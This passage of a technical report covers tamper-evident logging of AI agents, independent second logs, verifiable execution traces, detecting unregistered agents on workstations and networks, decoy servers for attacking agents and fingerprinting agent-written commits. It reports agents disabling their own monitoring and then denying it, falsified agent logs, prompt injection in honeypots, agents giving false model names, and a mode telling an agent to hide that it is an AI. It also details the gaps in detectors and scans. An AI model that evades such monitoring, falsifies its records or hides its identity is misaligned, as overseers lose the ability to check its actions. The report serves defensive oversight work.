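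Protecting the log takes little computing. In one set of tests, recording an event with all the protections took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding an item to a list in memory, but one processor core still handled about 44,600 events per second. By comparison, a single call to a language model often takes a second or more.

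A company with chained logs can still delete personal data when retention limits require it. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers fingerprints of the content, and the content is stored in separate encrypted columns, so the company can erase those columns and still verify the chain.

A hash chain can reveal changes made to a log after it was written, but not entries that were false or missing from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding agent, and then made the software falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

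### Who keeps the log

Logs need to be out of an agent's reach, and the agent's own account is weak evidence. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened the monitoring meant to watch them and that one then falsely denied it. A company can record an agent's actions in the agent's own software, in a gateway that its requests pass through, or in the service that receives them.

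| Logging point | What it records | What it misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | Prompts, model replies, tool calls and approvals in the chat window | Actions outside the software's normal path, and what the service really did | Whoever controls the machine, often including the agent |
| A gateway | Requests and responses that pass through it, with their arguments | Direct connections and clicks in a browser | The gateway's administrators |
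| The receiving service | Every request that reaches it, and the actual result | The agent, if the credential names only the user; events in other systems | The service's administrators or supplier |

The agent's own software can log the agent's actions most completely, and in most current products it is the only software that logs them. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

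Logs can be incomplete without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent for coding, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the software rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs with one model, yet the logs looked complete. Careful reading is a poor safeguard. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and had human readers judge them by majority vote in groups of three. The readers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. Of the AI models tested, the one that best distinguished the two flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals.

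A second log, which the agent's software couldn't alter, worked much better. It recorded the traffic between the software and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. Dai and colleagues checked each log for items missing from the other. Using comparison rules fixed in advance, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. They also found genuine gaps in 15 of those 84, all left by SWE-agent.

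The test covered only coding tasks of seven minutes or less. A model that knew the rules got past the first version of the method by repeating genuine sentences from the record. This worked in all 35 attempts until Dai and colleagues changed one line. The second log also took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked.

In another test, the agent's software changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model. The log of model traffic therefore recorded the false pass, but the log of running programs recorded the failure. A company has the same reason to keep the payment service's own record of payment 1207, even if a gateway has logged the request.

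Signed logs have a similar limit. In another of Zhao's constructed examples, an agent's log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Comparing the two records shows that the log doesn't cover everything the account sent, but it doesn't identify who sent the fourth email.

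Zhao also proves that some claims can't be confirmed from the agent's records alone. Suppose a company says that a person approves every change to a supplier's account number. If the log of approvals is complete, one change without an approval disproves this. To confirm it, an auditor would have to rule out changes that nobody recorded. If the agent could have made such a change without affecting any independent record, the evidence would look the same whether the claim was true or false, so no analysis could confirm it, even if the records were signed.

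The approval needs an independent record too. In Zhao's main example, an agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the authorization server has no matching grant, so the log shows only that the agent's software recorded a confirmation under the user's name. In the invoice trace, Alice's approval is much better evidence if the authorization server, rather than the invoice agent, recorded it with the account number.

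Together, these results support keeping two records of important actions, written by systems that different teams run, and comparing them routinely. For the invoice agent, the two records could be the gateway's log and the payment service's log. The comparison would still miss actions that bypass the gateway under an employee's name, because the payment service would record them as the employee's own.

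### Conventions and draft standards

Most developers already record agent activity with OpenTelemetry or commercial tracing products such as LangSmith. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that these tools are designed for debugging, and that their logs are trustworthy only if the operator, who can edit them, is honest.

The most developed proposal for auditing is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which the IETF's workload identity group has adopted as the basis of its AI Identity Management System. The July text, IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), requires tamper-evident records. Each must include at least:

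- the authenticated agent and, where there is one, the user it acts for
- the tool or resource, the requested action and the decision to allow or refuse it
- the time and a correlation identifier
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal of access, and its cause

Zhao points out that this minimum leaves out arguments such as an email's recipient. It also leaves out the action's result. A log that met the minimum would show that the invoice agent had permission to edit "payees.yaml", but could omit the new account number. The draft also doesn't define a signed format for the record. *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), a separate IETF draft, proposes one.

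Other proposals would take the record out of the operator's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders must still trust the operator when an append-only log is kept inside the operator's own systems. One draft submitted to the IETF would have an independent party hold evidence of what agents did, in a form that others could verify without the operator's cooperation.

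Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular dispute. According to Zhao, the requirement will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the act lists and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. An international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage in September 2026.

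### Verifiable execution traces

A log may record that a model recommended a payment, but whoever runs the agent could have written the recommendation. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. It proposes verifiable execution traces, in which each model reply or tool result comes with a proof that others can check without trusting the machine that ran the agent. A published document lists the agent's components and the kind of proof required for each.

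One type of proof uses a notary. The agent's software and the notary jointly operate the encrypted connection to the model provider, so neither can complete it alone. The notary never learns what the messages say, but signs a fingerprint of them. The company can later disclose selected parts, and an auditor can check them against that signature. Grigor and colleagues compared this with two alternatives:

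| Method | What an auditor has to trust | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy inside protected hardware | The hardware maker and the model provider | About 1–20% slower than a direct call |
| Notarized connection | The notary and the model provider | 15–80% slower for the first message; 1.9 to 7.9 times as long by the 32nd |
| Cryptographic proof of the model's computation | The mathematics | About 15 seconds per token for a network with only 61,000 parameters |

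Notarized calls slow down as a conversation grows, because the agent sends the whole history again each time. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a direct call took 1.8 seconds, while a notarized one took 2.5 seconds at first and 6.6 seconds by the 32nd message. That delay would hardly matter for preparing a supplier payment, but it would be frustrating with an agent that makes hundreds of small calls. Cryptographic proofs are still far too slow for language models.

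The first two methods can show that a particular provider's server returned a particular reply, but the auditor still has to trust the provider to run the model it advertises. The operator can also withhold replies, so a set of valid proofs, like a signed log, may be incomplete.

If the provider keeps its own copies of the calls, a simpler check is to compare them with the company's log. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched their second log byte for byte.

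## Finding unregistered agents on company computers and networks

Separate identities and careful logs cover only the agents that somebody set up properly. To find the rest, a security team has to look for the traces agents leave on computers and networks. The search can start with the list of installed programs, which is the easiest evidence to collect, then move on to configuration files, browser extensions and access grants, and finish with running processes and their connections.

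The team has to repeat the search because agents leave behind unapproved scripts, scheduled jobs and tool servers, some of which call an AI model themselves. In Canale and Soulis's simple mathematical model of this risk, a company retires a share δ of its unapproved tools each month, while a fraction φ of them can create new tools, and each of those creates σ more per month. If σφ is larger than δ, the number of tools grows exponentially until something outside the model stops it. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, so their model is a reason to keep searching but can't be used to forecast the number of tools.

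### Searching one layer at a time

Endpoint-security products already inventory each computer's software by checking the registry and the disk every few hours. An inventory easily finds packaged products such as Claude Desktop or Cursor, but it doesn't show whether anyone uses them. If Alice writes her own agent in forty lines of Python, the inventory lists only Python. Windows also records which programs ran recently. On Canale's own workstation, these records showed that Claude Desktop was last used 18 days before the scan. For Alice's script, they would show only that Python ran.

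Microsoft Defender for Endpoint now looks for local agents, but it works from a list of named products. Canale and Soulis cite a study in which the security vendor Snyk found that its customers' security programs detect roughly a third of their organizations' AI tools.

Configuration files can reveal more about what an agent can do. Claude Desktop, Codex, Cursor and similar products each keep a file in the user's profile that lists the Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers the agent may start, and these servers supply its tools. The file is there even when the agent isn't running. Settings such as "OPENAI_BASE_URL" redirect an agent's model requests to another address. An unfamiliar address may belong to a relay, a server that passes requests on to a model provider under its own name.

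Many agents also read declarations stored inside a project's folder, which a search of user profiles misses. Vendors also change which folders their products use. An early version of Canale and Soulis's detector reported leftovers of GitHub's command-line agent on a machine that didn't have it, because another GitHub product had started using the same folder.

Browser extensions have fixed identifiers, so a search of the browser's folders can find known AI extensions, but it can't show which clicks an extension made. When an employee uses OAuth to let an outside agent read her mailbox, the mail provider records the application and its permissions. An administrator who reviews these records can find a cloud agent that leaves nothing on any company computer. The review misses agents that use a copied API key or an open browser session. It also doesn't reveal whether the supplier of an approved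 application has since added an agent to it.

The list of running processes shows each program's command line and which program started it. A working agent often appears as a tree, with the agent at the top and its tool servers, shells and browsers below. The list can expose a home-made agent, but only while it runs. An agent inside a virtual machine doesn't appear in the host's list, and an agent that edits files within its own process starts no other program.

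Finally, the operating system's connection table lists the remote address and owning process for every connection. If the address belongs to a model provider, the team knows which program is calling a model. A company's web proxy can check for the same destinations across the whole network, but it can't identify the process, so it can't distinguish an approved application from Alice's script if both call the same provider. The proxy also misses laptops used on other networks and models that run entirely on the laptop. Encrypted Client Hello, a standard published in March 2026, makes detection harder by hiding the server's name, although DNS queries and addresses can still reveal it.

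### Which agents leave which traces

Canale and Soulis sort agents into nine classes and their traces into six layers. The identity layer covers a program's file name, location and signature. The runtime layer covers command lines and related processes, and the network layer covers connections and listening ports. The installation, configuration and history layers show what somebody installed, set up or used earlier.

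| Class and example | Identity | Runtime | Network | Installation | Configuration | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line agents (Claude Code) | Main | Main | Main | Some | Main | Main |
| Desktop agents (Claude Desktop) | Main | Some | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| AI code editors (Cursor) | Main | Some | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Agents inside other editors (GitHub Copilot) | Some | Some | Main | Main | Main | Some |
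| Local model software (Ollama) | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Agentic browsers and extensions (Comet) | Main | Some | None | Main | Some | Main |
| Agent frameworks (CrewAI) | None | Some | Main | Main | Some | None |
| Home-made agents | None | Main | Main | None | Some | None |
| Supporting tools (MCP servers) | Some | Main | Some | Some | Main | None |

"Main" marks a layer that usually gives clear evidence of the class, and "some" marks a layer where the evidence is weaker or occasional. Browsers have no network entry because the detector ignores their connections and leaves web monitoring to the company's proxy.

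The classes overlap, since Claude Code can run inside another editor and start its own MCP servers. In practice, a product leaves much more evidence than a home-made agent. On the test workstation, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers, including an editor extension and a history folder. A short Python script that behaved similarly left only a connection to Anthropic's servers and a shell it had started.

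### The argument from behavioral twins

A home-made agent has no product name to search for. Searching by behavior alone, for programs that hold a connection to a remote service and run commands, also turns up ordinary developer tools. For example, the command "npm install" downloads packages over an encrypted connection and runs their installation scripts through a shell.

Canale and Soulis make this precise by dividing what a detector can observe into behavior and identity. The behavior of a program p, written β(p), includes its process tree and the number, timing and volume of its connections. Its identity, ι(p), includes the names of the program and of the services it contacts. Programs a and b are behavioral twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector f that uses only behavior must then treat them alike:

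```text
if β(a) = β(b), then f(a) = f(b)
```

Suppose Alice's agent fetches instructions from a model every few seconds and passes them to a shell. If she replaces the model's address with a package index's address, the program becomes an ordinary automation script that behaves the same way. A detector that uses only behavior must either flag both programs or miss the agent.

The logic is trivial, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, so how much it matters in practice depends on how closely real automation resembles real agents. Language models send their replies in a stream of small pieces, and an agent often runs its next command just after a reply ends. A detector that measured this rhythm might separate many agents from ordinary scripts. Canale and Soulis did not test such a detector, so their evidence applies only to simple rules about processes and connections. Still, software on the laptop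 can usually identify which service a program is calling, which is easier than inferring it from timing.

Knowing which AI service a program connects to also isn't enough to identify it as an agent. A chat program and an agent may both connect to Anthropic, but only the agent acts on the reply.

### Joining behavior to identity

Their open-source program for Windows, Agent Detector, therefore looks for a connection to a model and for signs of action by the same process. It scans every hour, reads only information already on the computer and sends nothing over the network. A scan works roughly like this:

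1. The detector lists the running processes and the connections each one holds.
2. It compares the remote addresses with a catalog of 184 entries for model services.
3. For each process that is talking to a model, it checks whether a shell or interpreter is among the process's children or grandchildren. If so, it reports a probable agent.
4. It adds evidence from configuration, installation and history, and produces one finding for each tool and user.

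The second step is the difficult one. Anthropic publishes address ranges that it uses only for its API, so a connection to one of them is good evidence by itself. Many other providers use a content-delivery network, whose addresses also serve unrelated websites. For these, the detector checks Windows' DNS cache, which temporarily stores the names the computer has looked up and the addresses it received. If the cache links the address to OpenAI's API, the detector attributes the connection to OpenAI. It marks this finding as low-confidence unless the process has also started a shell.

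Tool servers, programs that load a model locally, automated browsers, and relays that appear in configuration settings each trigger a separate warning.

### The test on one workstation

To test the detector, Canale and Soulis wrote 12 synthetic agents. Most kept a connection to a real model service, called it every five seconds with an invalid key, and sent a harmless command to a shell each time. Another three programs were AI components without the full loop, such as a script that called a model but had no tools. The nine harmless workloads were three behavioral twins, five ordinary developer tasks, and a script that had inherited a model-address setting but didn't use it.

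They ran each test five times with ordinary user rights on one workstation and compared the detector with three simpler rules. In the table, a program counts as flagged if a rule flagged it in most runs.

| Rule | Agents flagged (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known product file names | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% |
| Interpreter with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 4 | 69% | 75% |
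| Any program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 4 | 71% | 83% |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Both behavioral rules flagged all three twins and "npm install". On the workstation, the broader rule also flagged the VS Code editor and the Windows file manager. Agent Detector also flagged all three AI components, which don't count toward precision or recall because they aren't agents.

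The perfect score is limited evidence of how well the detector works. Each scan ran within seconds of an agent starting, when the evidence was fresh. Two agents appeared in only three of the five runs. In a second set of five runs with administrator rights, the detector found 11 of the 12 agents. The test cases had also helped to improve the detector. Version 0.3.0 wrongly flagged the script with the inherited setting, and version 0.3.1 missed all four agents whose providers used content-delivery networks.

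The count is also generous, because for two of the 12 agents the usual finding was only that a program was connected to Anthropic, and the script without tools produced the same finding. The detector also recorded one of those two agents driving an automated browser, so it had evidence of action for 11 of the 12. It recorded both a model connection and a shell for 10. The broader behavioral rule also flagged 10 agents, but it flagged the twins as well.

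The sample is too small to rank the detectors. The 95% confidence interval for precision runs from 74% to 100% for Agent Detector and from 39% to 91% for the narrower behavioral rule. Precision also depends on how many twins the test's designers included.

### Evidence that disappears within minutes

A detector that relies on the DNS cache can identify the service an agent is connected to only until the DNS record expires. Canale and Soulis ran agents that each kept one connection open to OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter or Groq, and scanned them every 15 seconds for six minutes. The records expired within a minute for OpenAI and after two to five minutes for the others, while the agents stayed connected throughout. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open for a long time.

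Scans can miss agents that work in bursts. One synthetic agent sent a request to Anthropic every ten seconds, closed the connection five seconds later, and started a short-lived shell each time. In 40 scans at random moments, the detector reported it 15 times, or 38%. Only four scans caught a connection and a shell at the same time.

Repeated scans help if the agent works all day. If each hourly scan has an independent 38% chance of finding the agent, eight scans would find it about 98% of the time. If the provider is behind a content-delivery network, the detector also needs the shell. Each scan then has a 10% chance (four successes in 40), and eight scans would find the agent only about 57% of the time. An agent that works for ten minutes a day would probably escape detection for weeks.

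The detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside Windows' built-in Linux environment, and one that used a relay written directly into its code. Continuous monitoring would probably catch the five-second agent. Microsoft's Sysmon can log every new process, connection and DNS query, so a rule could look for a process that looks up a model provider and then starts a shell. Canale and Soulis did not test this approach, and it would require storing much more data. Continuous monitoring would not help with the relay, because the catalog doesn't list the relay's name.

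Every scan writes a summary to the event log, so a day without summaries may mean that somebody turned the scanner off.

### A notice in place of blocking

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it leaves the agent running and shows the user a notice. The notice lists the detected tools, marks each as approved or unapproved, and links to the company's AI policy. The user has to tick a box before closing it, and the detector then records which version of the text the user accepted. The notice reappears at every scan while the agent remains.

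Canale and Soulis chose to notify employees instead of blocking the program because a well-meaning employee may only need to learn that a policy exists, and because blocking may drive people to personal devices that the company can't monitor. Other products can already block a program if the company decides to. Microsoft's discovery tool runs silently, so employees don't learn about the policy from it.

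The notice makes false positives more disruptive, because each one interrupts someone who did nothing wrong. An hourly reminder may also lead people to click carelessly, a problem NIST warns about with approval requests. The record of acceptance is weak evidence, because any program running under Alice's account, including her agent, can write the same entry. For a first deployment, the detector has a silent mode that lets a company check its false positives before anyone sees a notice.

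### What encrypted traffic still shows

Some machines on a company's network, such as contractors' laptops, won't have a detector. Their traffic is normally encrypted, but anyone who records it can still see the size, direction and timing of each packet. These patterns can reveal what an agent is doing. A web search may cause one burst of traffic for retrieval and another for the summary, while image generation starts with text, followed by a pause and then a large burst.

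*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system that learns such traffic patterns and was built to demonstrate a privacy risk. The researchers studied 50 popular custom GPTs, which are specialized versions of ChatGPT that people use through a browser. An ordinary question might not trigger an agent's special tools, so they first asked each GPT to describe its functions and suggest requests that would trigger them. They refined these into 150 prompts per GPT and sent them through an automated browser while recording the traffic.

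AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 equal time windows. For each window, it counts the packets and bytes traveling in each direction. This turns every conversation, however long, into a grid of 7,200 numbers. A neural network then learns which grids belong to which GPT. Packet counts mainly capture the sequence of steps, while byte counts help distinguish text from images and files.

With 7,311 recordings, AgentPrint identified the GPT with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. The score fell to 0.848 when the test included GPTs outside the list of 50. Both scores use all the browser's traffic, including content from other websites. With only the traffic to ChatGPT, the scores were 0.824 and 0.812, respectively. For recognizing five kinds of behavior, such as generating an image, the paper reports an F1 score of 0.924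 in the main text and 0.889 in the appendix.

These results apply to agents on OpenAI's servers. AgentPrint can suggest which GPT Alice opened, but it wasn't built to show whether a program on her laptop is running commands. It also assumes that she uses one agent at a time and that its traffic can be separated from her other browsing.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded traffic from agents that ran locally, including Claude Code. Their dataset covers 3,114 sessions and 20 tasks in five categories, such as answering questions, writing code and attacking computer systems. The traffic varied with the tool the agent used. When Claude Code searched the web, most of the traffic went to the model provider, which performed the search. When it fetched a page, the laptop itself looked up the site's address and downloaded the page.

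In a test of 13 existing methods of traffic analysis, the best one identified the category of task in 72.7% of sessions. All 13 were more than 90% accurate at separating malicious sessions from harmless ones, but only 20 of the 209 test sessions were malicious, so a program that called every session harmless would score 90.4%. Seven methods missed more than half of the malicious sessions. One of the better methods, Deep Fingerprinting, which is used to recognize websites, caught 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged about two of the 189 harmless sessions.

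Network traffic can also reveal which model an agent uses. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a classifier distinguished ten models with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average recall across the models). It also identified the task of a group of cooperating agents with up to 90.7% accuracy. Many of the differences in traffic come from how fast each model produces text and how the server packages it. The models were fairly small and ran on the researchers' own server, and the classifier only had to choose from a known list. Models on a busy commercial service that updates them often would probably be harder to identify.

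All three datasets contain traffic from language models and agents, so they can't show how often a classifier would mistake an ordinary script for an agent, which is the problem that behavioral twins pose. Traffic analysis also gives a probability without identifying the program or the user behind it. A company could reasonably use it to choose which machines to examine, then look for stronger evidence on those machines.

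### Decoy services for intruding agents

An intruder's agent runs on a computer that the company can't search, so the company sees only the requests that reach its own servers. It can influence those requests by setting up a decoy service, or honeypot, that looks useful. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so any attempt to use it deserves attention.

Since 2024, researchers have built decoys for language models. Early versions contained hidden instructions telling an intruding agent to reveal itself, a technique called prompt injection. Current models often notice these instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried a published injection in 30 attacks by five models, and no agent gave its real model name. In the 21 runs the researchers could fairly assess, every agent recognized the injection, and 12 then called the system a trap.

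Some decoys require agents to give identifying information as a routine step in getting something valuable. One is a fake MCP server that offers access keys for electricity substations. An agent must state which model it uses before the server opens a session, then write a log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback note to get the keys. In 14 of 15 attacks, the agent gave its real model name.

Agents often gave false model names, even without instructions to hide. They commonly named retired models. In one run, an agent using Grok 4.6 tried 69 different names in 123 attempts and gave its exact model name only once. Pasquini and colleagues found that ignoring retired models and obvious placeholders, then taking the first valid name, identified the right model in 89% of runs across three decoys, compared with 76% for simply taking the first name.

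If an agent gives no valid name, the system examines its writing. It breaks the text into sequences of two to five characters, gives more weight to the distinctive ones, and compares the result with samples from known models. Adding a new model requires only a few samples of its writing.

Identifying the program around the model, called the harness, requires different tests. One decoy leaks two tokens and a web address containing a password in a log. Some harnesses hide secrets before the model reads them, but they differ in what they hide. Hermes Agent masks both tokens but not the password, while Claude Code masks nothing, so the credential the agent tries to use helps identify its harness. The decoy also delays one reply for 150 seconds, which tests whether the harness ends the request, moves on while the request runs, or waits.

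With 15 candidate models, names and writing together identified the right model in 90% to 92% of attacks on two decoys. This held even when the attacks used a harness or a type of task missing from the training data. Most of the success came from the names. Writing alone identified the right model in 36% to 54% of attacks, depending on the decoy and the test, compared with about 7% for guessing. The harness tests identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

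An attacker can tell an agent to lie about its model. In a test with six models, this reduced the accuracy of declared names from 95% to 8%. Identifying the model from its writing still worked in 77% of runs, down from 81%. Pasquini and colleagues suggest accepting a declared name only if the detector has writing samples for that model, which raised the combined accuracy under deception from 8% to 79%. However, the false names in their test all belonged to models without samples. An attacker who used the name of a model with samples would defeat this fix, unless the system also checked whether the writing matched.

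A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attacks, including one that the decoy attributed to DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness. The laboratory tests included neither that model nor that harness. Every attacker in those tests was an agent, so the results don't show how often the system would mistake a human using a script for an agent. Decoys are unlikely to find Alice's invoice agent, because it has no reason to look for substation keys.

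Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which Rouxii, an agent for probing computer security, identified open-source honeypots 19% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 97% of the time when the prompt listed signs to look for.

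## Identifying agent work in code repositories

A company can't search the laptops of contractors or outside contributors to its open-source projects, but it receives their commits. Each Git commit records an author, a date, a message and the changes to the code. An agent may have left its name in the author field or the message. If it didn't, an investigator can examine only the wording of the message and the code.

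### Marks that agents leave

GitHub, which hosts many of the world's code repositories, marks the work of its own cloud agent unusually thoroughly. This agent, a version of Copilot, runs on GitHub's servers and works on a task in the background. In March 2026, GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* explained that Copilot is the author of each of the agent's commits and that the person who assigned the task is the co-author. The post also announced a new line in the commit message that links to the log of the agent's session. In April, GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* added a cryptographic signature. If Alice assigned the task, a simplified commit might look like this:

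```text
Author:  Copilot                                    [Verified]

    Round invoice totals to the nearest cent

    Co-authored-by: Alice <alice@example.com>
    Agent-Logs-Url: <link to the session log>
```

Programmers call the last two lines trailers. The author field shows that an agent acted, the first trailer names the person who started the task, and the second points to the log of what the agent did. A reviewer who finds an odd change can open the log and look for the reason.

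Git accepts whatever author name somebody types into its settings, so without a signature anyone could make a commit in Copilot's name. The signature covers the files, the message and the author, and GitHub marks the commit "Verified" if the signature matches a key it has on record. Some repositories accept only signed commits, and until April the agent couldn't work in them.

A "Verified" label next to Alice's own name is weaker evidence, because an agent on her laptop may be able to use her signing key. Squash merging loses the agent's signature because it combines the commits into a new one.

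Agents that run on a developer's machine usually leave less evidence of their work. Claude Code commits under the developer's account and adds a "Co-Authored-By: Claude" trailer. This lists the person as the author and the agent as the co-author, the reverse of GitHub's arrangement. The trailer is ordinary text that anyone can add or delete.

When a commit lists an agent as an author or co-author, the credit is usually genuine. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched 1.2 million commits from 2025 for such credits and found 48,563 agent commits. They checked 500 by hand and judged all 500 correct, though a credited agent may have contributed very little.

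Their data also give a rough indication of how many marks are missing. Each of the 2,168 repositories they selected had a configuration file or folder for Claude, Copilot or Cursor, but only 1,219 had a marked commit. In the other 949, the developers may have turned the marks off or used an agent but made the commits themselves.

### Why the marks are incomplete

Whether a commit has a mark depends largely on settings. According to *Agent or Human?*, Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and Cursor lets both users and administrators turn its trailer off. Microsoft's editor VS Code changed its default for naming Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases. Such a change can raise or lower the number of marked commits even if developers don't change how they work, so a graph of marked commits partly reflects changes in software defaults.

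Developers also submit agents' work from their own accounts. Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, examined 6,618 pull requests labeled as human in AIDev, a public dataset for studying coding agents. Of these, 334 (5.0%) contained explicit signs of an agent, such as a trailer naming the tool or a link to one of its sessions. This count is a minimum because agents' work can lack such signs. When a pull request has none, as with a disputed one to the media player open-tv, the repository may not contain enough evidence to determine who wrote it.

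A search can also overcount agent work if it includes generic "Co-authored-by" and "Signed-off-by" trailers. People also use these trailers to credit each other, and they appeared in 14.7% of the human pull requests. Ghaleb counted only trailers that named an AI tool, and estimates that including the generic ones would have roughly tripled the result.

A mark on a pull request also doesn't identify who wrote each commit inside it. *Agent or Human?* cites a study in which 45.1% of merged pull requests made with Claude Code were revised further, for example to fix bugs. A person may have made some of those revisions, even though the request is marked as the agent's.

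### A setting that removed attribution

In late March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. A routine update included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 source files, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach."

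Developers who read Claude Code's leaked source code found a setting named Undercover Mode. AkitaOnRails' *claude code source code leaked what we found inside* (2026), a programmer's blog post, explains that it applied to Anthropic employees who used Claude Code on public and open-source repositories. When active, the setting added instructions for the agent. The part quoted by a commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, prohibited co-author lines, the phrase "Claude Code" and "any mention that you are an AI" in commit messages and pull requests.

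One interpretation is that the setting was meant to protect confidential information. AkitaOnRails and the security company Trend Micro describe it as a way to stop the agent from accidentally revealing internal information, such as model codenames. *Inside Claude Code*, a DeepLearning.AI article, suggests that the setting may have let Anthropic test unannounced models and work with unannounced partners without revealing them.

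The setting can also be read as an attempt to make an agent's work look human. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analyzed the code, accepted the need to hide codenames but objected that "having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing," as quoted in Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. Kim also noted that a user could force the setting on but not off. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

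The quoted instructions fit both readings. Claude Code's usual trailer can include the model's name, so deleting the trailer would keep an unreleased model secret. But an instruction to leave out codenames would have done that too, without prohibiting any mention of AI. The purpose makes no difference to someone trying to detect agents, because the commits are unmarked either way. Other users didn't need the setting, since Claude Code's public options already let them change the attribution.

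### Telling one agent from another

If the marks are gone, the way an agent writes may still identify it. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, January 2026) tested whether a program could tell five coding agents apart. The study used 33,580 pull requests from the AIDev dataset, all submitted by agents: 21,793 by OpenAI's Codex, 4,967 by Copilot, 4,822 by Devin, 1,540 by Cursor and 458 by Claude Code.

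Ghaleb measured 53 features of each request and dropped 12 that largely duplicated others. The remaining 41 covered the commit messages, the description, the files and lines changed, and the time of submission. The classifier, XGBoost, built a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Ghaleb trained it on four-fifths of the requests and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with a different fifth held out each time until every request had been classified once.

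The classifier reached an average F1 score of 97.2%. This average weights each agent by its number of requests, so it mostly reflects performance on Codex, and always guessing "Codex" would be right 65% of the time. When all five agents count equally, the average is about 89%. Claude Code was the hardest to recognize. The classifier correctly identified only 57% of its 458 requests and attributed 137 of them to Devin.

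The study included no pull requests written by humans, and the classifier can only answer with the name of an agent, so it would attribute Alice's own pull requests to one. Ghaleb suggests that maintainers could use the classifier to flag likely AI work, but the 97.2% doesn't measure how well that would work, because it applies only to pull requests already known to be written by agents.

The follow-up study in August also found a problem with January's most important feature, the share of commit messages with more than one line. A trailer occupies its own line, so adding one to a one-line message makes it count as multi-line. Removing the trailers lowered the share from 84% to 28% for a typical Devin pull request and from 55% to 2% for a typical Copilot one. The January classifier had therefore learned partly from the agents' own disclosures.

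Such a feature can be misleading, as it was for Codex. Because the multi-line feature was so useful for recognizing Codex, the January paper described the agent's commit messages as unusually extensive. Ghaleb's later analysis found that they were very short, with a median of 35 characters, and that the feature had been useful because Codex scored low on it.

With the marks removed, XGBoost still distinguished the same five agents at an F1 score of 95.4%.

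### Telling agents from people

AgenTag, the system in the August study, also had to separate agents' pull requests from people's. Ghaleb collected the commit histories of 6,403 human pull requests in AIDev and compared them with equal numbers of agent requests.

To keep AgenTag from simply reading a label, Ghaleb removed the identifying marks in three steps: first trailers, then links to the tools and text from their templates, and finally any remaining tool names, even when "cursor" meant a database cursor. AgenTag then turned each pull request's title, description, commit messages and code into lists of numbers and trained a neural network to place similar authors' requests close together. It assigned each new request to the group with the nearest center.

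AgenTag separated agents from people with an F1 score of 0.89. It scored 0.85 using only a request's title and description, which anyone can read as soon as the request arrives, and 0.65 using only the code.

Part of the 0.89 score may reflect differences between projects rather than between authors, because AIDev's human pull requests come from more popular repositories than its agent pull requests. When Ghaleb matched the repositories by popularity, the score fell to 0.86. A stricter test used only the 810 repositories that contained both human and agent pull requests, with separate repositories for training and testing. In that test, the score from titles and descriptions was 0.81.

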